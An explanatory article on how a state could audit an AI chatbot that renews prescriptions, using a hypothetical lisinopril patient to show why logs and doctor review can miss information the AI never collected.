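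The reviewer can also compare the logged potassium with her chart to see whether the system received the right value, but only because she agreed to share her records. Surescripts does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. The state's memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, but let them decline both. If she had declined, the log might contain only her recollection that her last blood test was fine.

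An engineer would have to replay the case to find out whether the decision depended on the right things. They could change the date of the potassium result to last week and then to three years ago. If the AI approved the renewal every time, the result's age probably didn't affect its decision.

An analyst could check whether the error recurs by searching the logs for every lisinopril renewal with a potassium result more than a year old. The search would cover all patients, so the state would not need a sample to count cases of a known error.

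### Information that nobody collected

Suppose the woman had also felt weak for two weeks and was taking supermarket ibuprofen for her knee, neither of which is in the log. Weakness can be a sign of high potassium, and ibuprofen can raise potassium, especially in someone on lisinopril.

From a full transcript, a doctor could see that the chatbot asked about a cough and swelling but never about weakness, and might find the same omission in other interviews. The doctor still wouldn't know how the patient would have answered. A log that stored only the facts supplied to the model might not even show that the chatbot never asked about weakness.

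The ibuprofen is harder to detect. The chatbot asked about other medicines and she said she took none, perhaps because she didn't think of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine. The transcript looks complete, and Surescripts would not list something she bought without a prescription. Her blood pressure may also be missing, because the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure it (Drug Topics, 2026).

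Doctors who review the same record the AI used can't see what it leaves out unless they ask for more information. The 97% figure counts renewals that a doctor found appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Likewise, 250 reviews without an error would put an upper limit only on the rate of errors that are visible in the record.

The state argues that ordinary renewals also rely on incomplete information. In its memorandum, it notes that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from their own records, and that busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. The comparison is fair, since a hurried doctor could easily have missed the ibuprofen too. But the state also accepts in the memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the scheme covers.

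To measure these hidden errors, the state could have independent pharmacists contact a random sample of patients soon after renewal. The pharmacists could ask open questions, go through the medicines in the house, and arrange a blood pressure reading and any overdue blood test. They could also check patients whose doctors renewed their drugs in the usual way, to find out whether the AI misses more than a doctor does.
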